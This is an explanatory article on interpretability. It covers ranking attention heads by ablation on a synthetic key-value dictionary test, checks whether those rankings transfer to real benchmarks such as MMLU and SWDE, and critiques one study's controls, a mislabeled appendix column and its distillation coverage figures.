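# Ranking attention heads by ablation on a synthetic key-value retrieval test, and whether the rankings hold on real tasks

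## Attention heads, ablation scores and synthetic retrieval tests

Transformer language models contain many small parallel units, called attention heads, that move information between places in the input. Even a small model has several hundred. To find out which heads matter for looking something up, researchers switch them off one at a time while the model answers questions about a made-up dictionary, then rank them by how much accuracy falls. These rankings help explain how models retrieve information from their input, and engineers use them to choose which heads to keep when rebuilding a model to run more efficiently. Both uses assume that a ranking from an artificial test also holds on real tasks, but whether it does depends a good deal on how "holds" is defined.

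### What a head computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Only the attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's.

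Suppose a prompt lists "lamp: 31" and "river: 58" and then asks for the value of "river". At the last position, an attention head multiplies the current vector by a learned matrix to get a *query*. It multiplies the vector at every position so far by a second matrix to get *keys*, and by a third to get *values*. These keys and values are internal vectors, unrelated to the keys and values listed in the prompt. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the dimension of the key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the resulting scores and rescales them to add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, and a fourth matrix, the output projection, maps the average to a vector that the model adds to the one at the last position. If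 most of the weight falls on the position that holds "58", the head adds mostly information about "58".

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as a *residual stream*: the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. The usual textbook account stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result as letting each head add its own output separately. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) puts the whole arrangement in one line, for a fixed token position:

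$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Here $r_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in that layer, $H$ is the number of heads in the layer, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so L17H24 is head 24 in layer 17.

An attention head's output is one term in a sum, so an experimenter can remove it without changing the other heads in the same layer. But the removal alters the residual stream that later layers receive, which changes what they compute. The effect on the model's output therefore includes changes in any later computation that depended on the removed head.

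### Scoring a head by removing it

Ablation means removing a component's contribution while the model runs. The importance score of a head $h$ is the performance that goes missing:

$$I(h) = P(\text{intact model}) - P(\text{model with } h \text{ ablated})$$

$P$ can be any performance measure and is usually accuracy in lookup tests. The experimenter may replace the head's output with zeros, its average output over many inputs, or its output on a different prompt, and this choice can change the scores.

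Here is a ranking of four heads with invented numbers, for a model that answers 90% of lookups correctly when intact.

| Head | Accuracy without it | Importance score (points) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H3 | 62% | 28 | 1 |
| L6H7 | 81% | 9 | 2 |
| L2H5 | 89% | 1 | 3 |
| L11H0 | 91% | −1 | 4 |

The last head has a negative score because the model does slightly better without it, but the difference may be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the bottom two heads could easily swap places on another 1,000 questions. The top two would very likely keep their positions.

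Real rankings tend to have a few large scores and many near zero. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, masked heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model. Masking changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence), and 4 of those 8 changes were improvements.

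A single-head ablation score measures only the effect of removing one head while all the others stay, so a score near zero does not show that the head does nothing. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, because the other still does it, but removing both may have a large effect. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) avoid single-head ablation for this reason in *Beyond Head Importance*, a study of models that process video. In each of 3,000 trials, they ablate a random quarter of all the heads together, and they score each head by the average loss over the trials in which it was ablated. Michel and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important. Ordering the heads by single-head ablation scores worked less well than ordering them by a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the model's error is to each head.

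### Why researchers use made-up lookups

Answering a question from a real benchmark usually requires several abilities at once. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the model needs some knowledge of the subject, but it must also find and output the letter printed next to the right option. If ablating a head lowers the MMLU score, the ablation could have impaired either ability.

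When a key-value test uses random pairs, the model can't have learned from its training data that "river" goes with 58, so if it answers correctly, it must have retrieved the number from the prompt. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, identify retrieval heads on a key-value test because it measures retrieval without interference from lost knowledge. A retrieval head is one that a given test identifies as fetching information from earlier in the input, so which heads qualify depends on the test. A synthetic test is also easier to control, because the experimenter knows where the answer is and can move it, add pairs to make the task harder, and generate enough new questions to offset noise in the scores.

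Researchers first used these tests to examine whole models. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models lists of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. Every key and value was a UUID, a long random identifier, chosen to remove as much natural language as possible. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) used associative recall, an older task in which a model reads pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and must complete "A" with "4".

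Both papers also give an early warning that a lookup test can measure the right skill and still be too easy, or too uniform, to predict what happens on real text. Liu and colleagues found that putting the question before the data as well as after it made models nearly perfect at the UUID task, but barely changed the pattern of their errors when they answered questions from real documents. Arora and colleagues compared transformers with architectures based on gated convolutions, which mix tokens through fixed filters and need less compute. Earlier work had shown that these convolutional models could solve associative recall perfectly. On real text they still predicted words less well than transformers, and 82% of that gap came from words that a model could have recalled from earlier in the same passage. The old test had one query per input and a small vocabulary, whereas ordinary text requires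 many recalls at varying distances. When Arora and colleagues built a version with several queries per input, the difference between the architectures appeared in the synthetic test too.

### Three meanings of transfer

A ranking *transfers* if it holds on a task other than the one that produced it. People use the word to make at least three different claims, and each requires a separate measurement.

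**Necessity.** Removing the top-ranked heads harms the real task. The obvious measure is the fall in the real task's score, but removing any twenty heads may do some harm. The experimenter therefore needs a *matched random control*: ablate equally many randomly chosen heads, preferably from the same layers, and see how much of the damage appears anyway. Matching by layer matters because heads in some layers may be more costly to lose than heads in others, whatever they do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, define the effect of a head set $S$ as

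$$E(S) = \bar{r} - t$$

where $t$ is the task score after ablating $S$ and $\bar{r}$ is the mean score after the random ablations. They draw three random sets, each with the same number of heads per layer as $S$, from outside the retrieval heads. In one of their tests a voice reads out a six-digit number somewhere in a long video, and the model must report it. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, images, audio and video, got 98.3% of these right when intact, 96.9% after random ablations, and none after the ablation of its retrieval heads, here the top-ranked 5% of all its heads. $E$ is then 96.9 points, and the control accounts for only 1.4 points of the raw drop.

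*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models learn to label sentences from a few examples in the prompt. It identifies heads that copy the category of each example sentence onto the label that follows it. Ablating six specific heads from this group did no more harm than ablating six random heads from the same layers. Without that comparison, any drop from ablating the six might have been taken as evidence that they have a special role. The copying heads do seem to have one, but about twenty of them share it, and no single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect. Gao and Gao also check every set of heads on a fresh batch of prompts. This is a sensible precaution for any ranking, because the highest of several hundred noisy scores will include some that are high by chance.

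**Sufficiency.** Keeping only the top-ranked heads preserves performance on the real task. This is a much stronger demand than it may sound, because the top heads now have to manage without the others. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, measure it with a normalized score:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(H) = \frac{F_H - F_\emptyset}{F_M - F_\emptyset}$$

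$F$ is the model's average preference for the right answer over the wrong one. $F_M$ is its value in the intact model, $F_\emptyset$ its value with everything ablated, and $F_H$ its value when only the heads in $H$ remain. If $F_M$ were 5, $F_\emptyset$ 1 and $F_H$ 4, the kept heads would preserve three quarters of the difference between the intact and fully ablated models. A result near 1 means that the kept heads are sufficient. The same formula can test necessity if $H$ contains every head except the top ones. A result near 0 then means that the top heads are necessary.

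Studies that rebuild models often use a simpler share. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, keep a handful of a model's attention heads, replace the rest with state-space components (recurrent units that store a fixed-size summary of the past), and train the new "student" model to imitate the original "teacher". Their measure, *coverage*, is the student's mean score on a group of benchmarks as a percentage of the teacher's. This mean can hide large differences on individual benchmarks. If the teacher scores 40 and 80 on two benchmarks, a student with 38 and 76 has 95% coverage, and so does a student with 20 and 94. Training can also let the replacement components take over work that the discarded heads used to do. High coverage therefore shows that the kept heads are enough when combined with trained replacements, which is a weaker claim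 than that they would be enough in the original model.

The heads that are individually necessary for a task may not be enough to perform it. Michel and colleagues could remove almost any single head with little loss in performance, but they could prune only about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and about 40% in the language model BERT, before performance began to drop sharply. A set of heads may also be sufficient for a task without being necessary, because other heads can do the same work if that set is removed.

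**Rank agreement.** The synthetic test and the real task put all the heads in roughly the same order. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which ignores the size of the scores and compares only the positions. With $n$ heads and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a head's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0, and reversed orders −1. Suppose a real task ranks the four invented heads in the same order as before, except that the top two change places. Then $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 0.8$. If the *bottom* two change places instead, $\rho$ is again 0.8, although the first change would matter to someone who wants to keep only the best head and the second is probably noise. In a model with hundreds of heads near zero, that kind of noise can pull $\rho$ down even when the two tasks agree on every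 head anyone cares about.

So researchers often report *top-k overlap* as well, the number of heads that appear among the top $k$ in both rankings. This count should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is $k^2/n$ for two independent random selections of $k$ heads from $n$. The video models of Yang and colleagues have 384 heads each, so the top quarter is 96 heads. If two sets of 96 were chosen at random, each head in the first would have a one in four chance of being in the second, giving an expected overlap of 24. For the top ten of 512 heads, the expected overlap is only about 0.2, so even two shared heads would be notable.

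Tied scores can inflate the overlap between lists of top-ranked heads. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten highest-scoring heads in different versions of a small model trained on logic proofs. The overlap was high when they used a fixed rule to choose among tied heads, but fell sharply when they chose at random. A fixed rule can put the same heads in every list for reasons unrelated to the model. Accuracy-based rankings are prone to this problem because, on a test of 1,000 questions, every score is a multiple of 0.1 percentage points and many heads may score exactly zero.

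In 2019, Michel and colleagues repeated their ablations on text from a different domain and found a correlation above 0.5 between the two sets of effects, but the task itself, translation or sentence inference, stayed the same. Yang and colleagues compared different tasks, ranking the heads of four video models once for recognizing actions and once for recognizing objects. They found values of $\rho$ from 0.17 to 0.61, with 34 to 57 heads shared between the top quarters, against the 24 expected by chance. The results for VideoMAE V2, the model with the weakest agreement, show that one of the three claims can have strong support when another has little. Its $\rho$ was only 0.17, yet ablating the top quarter of its action heads lowered its score on objects by 11.1 points, while ablating the bottom quarter did not lower it at all. The bottom quarter is a generous comparison, because ablating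 those heads had already done almost no harm on actions. Ablating a matched random set would probably have done some damage, which would put $E$ somewhat below 11.1.

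## The key-value dictionary experiment of 2025

Bick and colleagues built their key-value test to explain why recurrent state-space models (SSMs) match transformers on many benchmarks of factual knowledge but do worse on MMLU unless they train for much longer. They suspected that SSMs often encode the answer to an MMLU question but fail to retrieve the letter of the matching choice. They traced this retrieval to a few heads and found that the same heads also help a model look up values in a made-up key-value dictionary. They then used the dictionary to rank the heads of six models, disabled the top-ranked heads, and reran real benchmarks to test whether the rankings transferred.

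### Two heads in a shortened model

The search began with whole layers. Bick and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, numbered 0 to 31, one by one from the end and tested what remained on MMLU and on six "knowledge-focused" benchmarks. On those six, the model's choice is the candidate answer whose full text it gives the best likelihood score, so it never has to name a letter. Scores on the knowledge tasks fell steadily as layers were removed, while the MMLU score held up until layer 17 was removed and then collapsed.

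The experiment kept layers 0 to 17, about four billion parameters, and zeroed heads one at a time in layers 16 and 17. L16H22 and L17H24 mattered most. With all the other heads in those two layers removed, the shortened model still scored 66.3% on MMLU, close to the full model's 68.1%. Also removing L16H22 lowered the score to 24.4%, and removing L17H24 instead lowered it to 25.6%. Guessing gives 25%, since each question has four options.

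One head per layer is enough in layers 16 and 17, as long as all 512 heads in layers 0 to 15 stay in place.

Scores on the knowledge tasks stayed at about 39% throughout. Guessing would score about 33% on average, because four of the six benchmarks generally offer four options and the other two offer two. Bick and colleagues take the steady scores as a sign that the ablations left the model's knowledge alone, but the scores could not have fallen much even if the ablations had damaged it.

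Bick and colleagues also conclude from the shortened model that success on MMLU depends more on retrieval than on knowledge, which seems too strong. A model with perfect letter retrieval and no knowledge would score 25%, so a score of 66% requires a good deal of knowledge. The shortened model may do poorly on the knowledge tasks because the fourteen missing layers help turn knowledge into sensible probabilities for whole answers. The ablations do show that the shortened model needs both heads to answer MMLU questions, though it has no later layers that could make up for a missing head.

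### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Bick and colleagues use a two-step mechanism to explain why losing either head would be as bad as losing both. One of their examples is a question about wireless networks, with each option on its own line and "Access Point" as option B.

L16H22 is a *gather head*. At the line break that ends each option, it puts most of its attention on that option's letter, full stop and words. It then adds the information it has collected to the residual stream at the line break, so the vector there holds a summary of the option's letter and content together.

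L17H24 is an *aggregate head*. It acts one layer later, at the last position in the prompt, just after "Answer:". Its query matches the four line-break vectors to different degrees, and it gives most of its attention weight to the one that ends the correct option. The head copies the summary in that vector to the last position, which lets the model output "B".

Without the gather head, the line breaks hold no usable summaries. If only the aggregate head is missing, the summaries exist but never reach the position where the model has to answer. Retrieval therefore fails when either head is missing, which fits the scores near 25%.

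Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already described such a pair in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a study of how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They named the heads "content gatherer" and "correct letter" heads. Bick and colleagues argue that the second name is too narrow, because those heads also retrieve things other than answer letters. They also argue that SSMs develop the same two roles.

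They checked the mechanism by restricting what the heads could attend to. In the shortened models, a gather head could attend only within its own option, and an aggregate head only to the final token of each option. MMLU accuracy stayed the same in Llama-3.1-8B and in two SSMs, Llamba-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, so the permitted connections are enough for this one benchmark. Without the restriction, the heads also attend to other tokens, including some unrelated to the question.

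### The dictionary and the ranking

A dictionary with one entry per line is laid out like a list of options, so the same pair of heads should help there too. The prompt begins with "Memorize the following dictionary", lists random words with random numbers, such as "scallops:84", and ends with "The value of the key 'scallops' is". Bick and colleagues score each candidate value by its log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it as a continuation, and take the highest-scoring candidate as the answer. Because the model doesn't have to write anything, it can't be marked wrong for formatting an answer oddly.

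The experiment ran the full 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B on 55 versions of the test with increasing numbers of pairs, using 1,000 samples for each. With 20 pairs, the intact model got 85.6% right. Without head L16H22 it got 76%, and without L17H24 it got 62%. Both drops are far too large to be noise at that sample size. Removing L17H24 also reduced accuracy more as the number of pairs grew, so a ranking from a 20-pair dictionary might differ from one made with 5 pairs or 100.

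Bick and colleagues first found the heads behind these results using MMLU, a real task, and then tested them on the synthetic dictionary task. Next they reversed the procedure and started with the dictionary. On the 20-pair test, again with 1,000 samples, they zeroed one head at a time and ranked the heads within each of the six models by the remaining accuracy. Researchers had already used needle tests to rank transformer heads in a broadly similar way, and Bick and colleagues later used dictionary rankings to decide which heads a distilled model should keep.

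### What a missing space does to the scores

The prompt stops at "is", with no space after it. Bick and colleagues found that leaving out this space makes the effect of removing a single head visible in dictionaries of 20 to 30 pairs. In the natural format, they needed far longer dictionaries to see the effect.

The reason is probably Llama's tokenizer, which treats the space before a number as a separate token. In normal text, the model would output a space after "is" and then the number. Without the space, the model has to produce the number one step early. The scoring compares the candidates only with one another, so a general preference for a space can't by itself make an answer wrong. The missing space must somehow make it harder for the model to tell the right value from the others.

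One could argue that making the task harder is a harmless way to make the test more sensitive. In the natural format, 20 pairs may be so easy for the model that the other heads compensate when any one head is ablated, and nearly every importance score comes out at zero. A harder task uses up that spare capacity, so the scores show which heads do the retrieving. Researchers need some difference between the heads to rank them, and short dictionaries take less compute to run than long ones.

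The odd format might also change which heads matter. A head might rank high because it helps the model produce a number in an unusual place, and do little when the space is present. A long dictionary in the natural format would also be a harder test, because the model has more entries to confuse. The two tests might still agree on the top heads, which could be checked by comparing their rankings. An importance score describes a head on a particular prompt, down to the last character. If one space can decide whether a head appears to matter, it would be rash to assume that the ranking carries over to web pages and mathematics problems without testing it.

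### Disabling the top-ranked heads on real tasks

The transfer test disables the 10, 20 or 30 highest-ranked heads together in the full model. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Benchmark | What the model must do | Intact | 10 heads off | 20 heads off | 30 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Give the letter of the right option, in 57 subjects | 68.1 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school mathematics problems told in words | 27.3 | 21.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
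| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Solve varied problems that need several steps of reasoning | 45.1 | 37.7 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| SWDE | Extract stated facts from the text of web pages | 90.8 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Knowledge tasks | Prefer the right answer among full-text candidates | 68.5 | 67.1 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage (perplexity: lower is better) | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

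The knowledge tasks are ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), OpenBookQA (elementary science facts and their uses), PIQA (everyday physical common sense), Winogrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a description). They serve as the control, because their scores should also have dropped if disabling 20 heads made the model worse at everything. They fell by only 3.7 points, while MMLU fell by 30. MMLU lost $(68.1-38.1)/(68.1-25)$, or about 70%, of its margin over random guessing, compared with about 11% for the knowledge tasks.

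So the damage is selective across tasks, which is real evidence that these heads are necessary for the affected tasks. But Bick and colleagues report no ablation of random heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether the damage is specific to these heads. Twenty heads are only 2% of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it would be surprising if ablating an arbitrary 2% lowered the MMLU score by 30 points. The actual drop is unknown, though, particularly if the random heads came from the same layers.

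The knowledge tasks can't fill this gap, because they may be less sensitive to damage than the others. GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer, often over many steps, and a mistake at any step can spoil it. If some damage added a 1% chance of a fatal error at each token, a 100-token solution would go wrong about 63% of the time. Errors don't accumulate this way when the model chooses between finished answers, so random ablations might also hurt GSM8K much more than the knowledge tasks. The intact model's GSM8K score is also low, although the same model solves most of these problems under more favorable prompting, so the set-up may have been fragile before any heads were removed. The drop on MMLU is more convincing than the drop on GSM8K, because MMLU requires only a one-letter answer and errors can't accumulate.

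SWDE tests pulling a stated fact from a web page, which is about the closest task in the table to looking up a value in a dictionary. Yet turning off 20 heads lowered its score by only 12%, roughly the share of their margin above chance that the knowledge tasks lost. A much larger drop would be expected if the ranking had picked out the heads for retrieval in general. Perhaps web pages offer so many cues that other heads can find the fact. The result also depends on the model, since turning off 20 heads in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B cut the SWDE score by a third, from 85.8 to 57.5.

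The results support the ranking's selection of heads more than its order. Disabling the top ten heads lowers Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 6.2 points, and disabling the next ten as well lowers it by another 23.8. Llama-3.2-3B shows the same pattern, with losses of 7.2 and then 20.9 points. If the dictionary test ordered heads by their importance for MMLU, the first ten should have caused the larger loss. The order could still be roughly right if both groups perform the same function, so that the score falls sharply only when both are disabled. Disabling only the heads ranked 11 to 20 would distinguish these explanations. Without that test, the results do not support the claim of rank agreement.

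### The same questions in two formats

ARC-Challenge allows a closer comparison because it has two versions with the same questions, so any knowledge that helps with one should help with the other. In the regular version, the model rates full-text answers, as in the other knowledge tasks. In the chat version, it generates its answer in a conversation, and only an exact match counts.

The intact Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.3% on the chat version and 54.9% on the regular one. With 20 heads ablated, the chat score fell by 35 points to 49.3%, and the regular score by 7.6 points to 47.3%. Bick and colleagues conclude that the ablation impaired retrieval but left the knowledge in place, and that how much retrieval a benchmark requires depends partly on how it presents its questions.

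This is better than comparing MMLU with a different set of questions, but the two versions differ in more than their need for retrieval. Generating an answer also requires following the conversation and producing the expected format, and ablation could damage either. The regular version also lost 7.6 points, a quarter of its margin above chance. When Bick and colleagues disabled 30 heads instead of 20, the chat score rose from 49.3% to 53.6%. The third batch of ten heads clearly did nothing useful for this benchmark once the first twenty were gone, whatever it contributed to the dictionary test.

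### Weaker heads in SSMs, shared heads in hybrids

SSMs have no attention, but the way they mix information between tokens can be written as a matrix of weights, much like an attention pattern, and divided into heads. Llamba-8B, an SSM trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, has smoother patterns than Llama-3.1-8B does. A transformer's aggregate head puts its weight on one line break, while the Llamba head also puts some on the neighboring tokens.

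Disabling its top-ranked heads did much less harm. MMLU fell from 60.7% to 59.6% with 10 heads off, 59.0% with 20 and 58.1% with 30. Bick and colleagues attribute the slow decline to redundancy, because each SSM head retrieves poorly and the model spreads retrieval over many of them. They report that the model kept over 95% of its original performance with 30 heads off, which is right for MMLU and the knowledge tasks. However, SWDE lost 9.5% of its score, and perplexity on LAMBADA rose by 82%. SWDE also started at only 20.0%, against 90.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had less room to fall.

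The slow decline may also reflect chance in the Llamba ranking. Removing the top head left 38.2% accuracy on the dictionary, and removing the second left 44.6%. From the eleventh head to the last on the published list, the remaining accuracy rises only from 49.0% to 51.0%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Most of the 30 heads may therefore owe their places largely to chance, and disabling heads chosen more or less at random would also produce a slow decline. The results for the smaller Llamba-3B don't fit a gradual decline due to redundancy very well. Its MMLU score fell from 52.5% to 42.6% when the top ten heads were removed, then hardly changed as more were removed.

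A replacement experiment gives stronger evidence about one head. Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a Llamba-8B separately to copy the matching Llama layer, then combined the layers without further training. The combined model scored 64% on the knowledge tasks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. They then swapped in the original Llama layers one at a time. Most swaps did little or made things worse, but layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%. Swapping in only L17H24 gave 44%, and adding L17H27 brought it to 50%. A single attention head thus restored a large part of a real benchmark score, and the swaps of other layers serve as something like a control.

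Zamba2-7B, a hybrid model that combines SSM layers with attention reused at several depths, allows the most direct comparison between a dictionary ranking and heads chosen for a real task. Disabling the ten highest entries in its dictionary ranking lowered MMLU only from 65.1% to 63.0%. In a separate experiment, Bick and colleagues chose nine attention heads for their importance to MMLU and blocked their contributions at the last position. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%. Only one of the nine, L47H21, is also among the ten highest entries in the dictionary ranking.

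The two interventions differ, and the ten entries cover only two shared heads at different depths, but these details alone are unlikely to explain the gap between a 29-point drop and a 2-point drop. In this model, the dictionary ranking was poor at identifying the heads on which MMLU depends most. However, the same ten ablations lowered the GSM8K score from 60.5% to 40.1%, so the top entries did matter for at least one real task.

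### A column that does not fit its model

The paper's appendix lists about 50 top-ranked heads for each model, and something is wrong with the column headed "Llama-3.1-8B". The model has 32 heads per layer, numbered 0 to 31, but the column contains no head numbered above 23. If heads 24 to 31 were as likely as the others to rank high, the chance of none appearing would be less than one in a million.

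The appendix's ranking column for Llama-3.1-8B omits both L17H24 and L16H22. Removing each one alone left accuracies of 62% and 76%, respectively, on a 20-pair dictionary with 1,000 samples, the same settings the appendix gives for the ranking. Those accuracies would have placed L17H24 sixth and L16H22 twelfth. The main text also cites the appendix as showing that Llama-3.1-8B relies on L17H24 and L17H27, but the column contains neither.

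The accuracies don't fit either. More than half of them are above the intact model's score of 85.6%, and the last one is 90.3%. Because the column lists the heads whose removal leaves the *lowest* accuracy, removing any one of the other 900-plus heads must have left accuracy at about 90% or higher. It is implausible that removing almost any head would improve the model by five points. The intact model in that run must have scored around 90% or more, so the run used either a different model or a different version of the test.

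Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads per layer, which would explain why the column's head numbers go no higher than 23. Five of the column's top ten heads also appear, with the same layer and head numbers, in the top ten of the "Llama-3.2-3B" column. Two unrelated lists would share about 0.1 heads by chance. Meta made the smaller model by pruning the larger one, so some overlap is possible, but pruning usually changes the numbering. A program that stopped at head 23 by mistake could explain why L17H24 is missing, but not why L16H22 is. The column most likely holds results from Llama-3.2-3B under slightly different conditions, labeled with the wrong model's name. The second version of the paper still has the mismatch between the text and the column.

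The error doesn't affect the results for L16H22 and L17H24, which come from separate experiments, but it makes it unclear which heads Bick and colleagues disabled in the Llama-3.1-8B transfer test. If they used a correct ranking and only printed the wrong one, the benchmark results stand as reported. If they used the printed list, they chose the 8B model's heads using another model's scores, and the 30-point fall on MMLU came from disabling a largely arbitrary set. A matched random control would have shown whether disabling arbitrary heads can lower the score that much. Until a corrected list appears, the printed column is not a reliable basis for deciding which heads to keep or remove in Llama-3.1-8B.

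## Rebuilding small models around their ten top-ranked heads

Disabling top-ranked heads tests whether a model needs them. In 2026, Bick and colleagues tested whether a few of these heads are enough for retrieval. They ranked a small transformer's heads on the key-value dictionary, kept the top few, replaced the rest with recurrent heads and trained the resulting model to imitate the original. Their abstract reports that ten heads out of 512 recover "over 95%" of the original model's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. This matters in practice because attention heads need a lot of memory on long inputs. However, the 95% figure includes the score on the dictionary test used to choose the heads.

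### How a recurrent head stores the past

An attention head keeps a key and a value for every token it has read, so its memory grows with the input. A recurrent head keeps a single matrix of fixed size, called its state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, give the general form for linear attention, and many recent SSMs work in much the same way:

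$$S_t = M_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = q_t^\top S_t$$

At each token $t$, the head uses $M_t$ to fade or edit the old state, adds the product of the new key and value, and reads the state with its query to produce the output $o_t$. If $M_t$ leaves the old state unchanged, the output is

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

This resembles attention without the softmax. A query for "river" returns the value stored under "river", plus a little of every other value whose key is not orthogonal to the query. With 64-dimensional keys, at most 64 can be mutually orthogonal, so a dictionary with more than 64 keys must produce some interference. The head can reduce the interference by fading old entries, but it then loses the information stored in them.

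Recurrent components save a lot of memory, though. At the head size of Llama-3.2-1B, a 64-by-64 state takes as much memory as one set of attention keys and values for 32 tokens. Hybrid models are designed to get both benefits by using attention for exact lookup and recurrent components for most other work. Hybrids trained from scratch, such as Jamba and MiniMax-01, typically have whole attention layers at regular intervals, for example one for every three or seven recurrent layers.

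In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off all the attention in three such hybrids, and every model scored 0% on a needle test, which requires finding one relevant sentence in a long text. Jamba maintained near-perfect retrieval with about 15% of its attention heads, although Michalak and Abreu chose those heads by how narrowly each one focused its attention rather than by ablation.

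### From a ranking to a trained student

Bick and colleagues converted two models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their detailed comparisons use the Llama model, which has 16 layers of 32 heads. They ranked the heads by ablation on the dictionary, as before, then copied the top $k$ into the student at their original layers. They filled the remaining positions with recurrent heads, so one layer can contain both attention and recurrent heads.

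Training had two stages. The recurrent components first learned to reproduce the output of each of the teacher's blocks, and then the whole student learned to match the teacher's predictions. Training used 12 billion tokens, half from educational web pages and half from mathematical text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. For the Llama student, Bick and colleagues repeated the second stage with the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as teacher.

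With billions of tokens of training, the retained heads only need to supply whatever the replacements can't learn.

### The headline without the dictionary

The retrieval-heavy group contains SWDE, GSM8K, MMLU, LAMBADA (here the percentage of last words predicted correctly) and the dictionary test. These are the scores for Llama-3.2-1B and its students:

| Test | No attention heads | Top 10 heads | Top 20 heads | Teacher | Share of the gap closed by 10 heads |
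|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWDE | 27.7 | 71.1 | 72.5 | 78.6 | 85% |
| GSM8K | about 25 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 33.1 | all of it |
| MMLU | 39.2 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 43% |
| LAMBADA | 50.7 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 60.1 | 37% |
| Dictionary | about 16 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 | nearly all |

Coverage divides the student's mean by the teacher's, which is the same as dividing their totals. With the dictionary included, the ten-head student has

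$$\frac{54.2+42.1+34.4+71.1+99.0}{60.1+46.0+33.1+78.6+99.3} = \frac{300.8}{317.1} = 94.9\%$$

The paper's table lists coverage with ten heads as 95.0%, so "over 95%" is a slight overstatement. With 20 heads, coverage is 95.8%.

Leaving out the dictionary test makes a bigger difference. Coverage is then $201.8/217.8 = 92.7\%$ for the ten-head student and $142.7/217.8 = 65.5\%$ for the student without attention. Bick and colleagues put the latter's coverage at roughly 50% with the dictionary included, and the 16% estimate for that test comes from this figure. Including the dictionary therefore raises the apparent benefit of ten heads from 27 points to about 45. Since the heads were chosen using the dictionary test, a high score on it is weak evidence of transfer. A rise from 65.5% to 92.7% on four other benchmarks is still a strong result for 2% of the heads.

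The four scores rise by about 59 points in total, and 43 of those points come from SWDE. The ranking therefore transfers best to the task most like the synthetic retrieval test that produced it. Performance on the knowledge-focused tasks does not drop, and the ten-head student has 101.3% coverage on them.

When Bick and colleagues disabled 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B in 2025, MMLU fell 30 points and SWDE only 11. The pattern reverses in the 1B students, where restoring ten heads adds 43 points to SWDE and 3 to MMLU. The models differ, but retraining probably explains much of the reversal. Recurrent heads can learn to track four short options and pick a letter, which a few attention heads do in an intact transformer. Finding an exact string in a long page is much harder with a fixed-size state. So the benchmark that drops most when heads are disabled in a finished model may not be the one that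 gains most from keeping them in a rebuilt model.

The student scores higher than its teacher on GSM8K, which complicates the comparison between them. This may be because half the training text was mathematical, and the larger teacher may also have helped. On the other three benchmarks, the ten-head student's total score is 90.6% of the teacher's, up from 63.7% with no attention heads.

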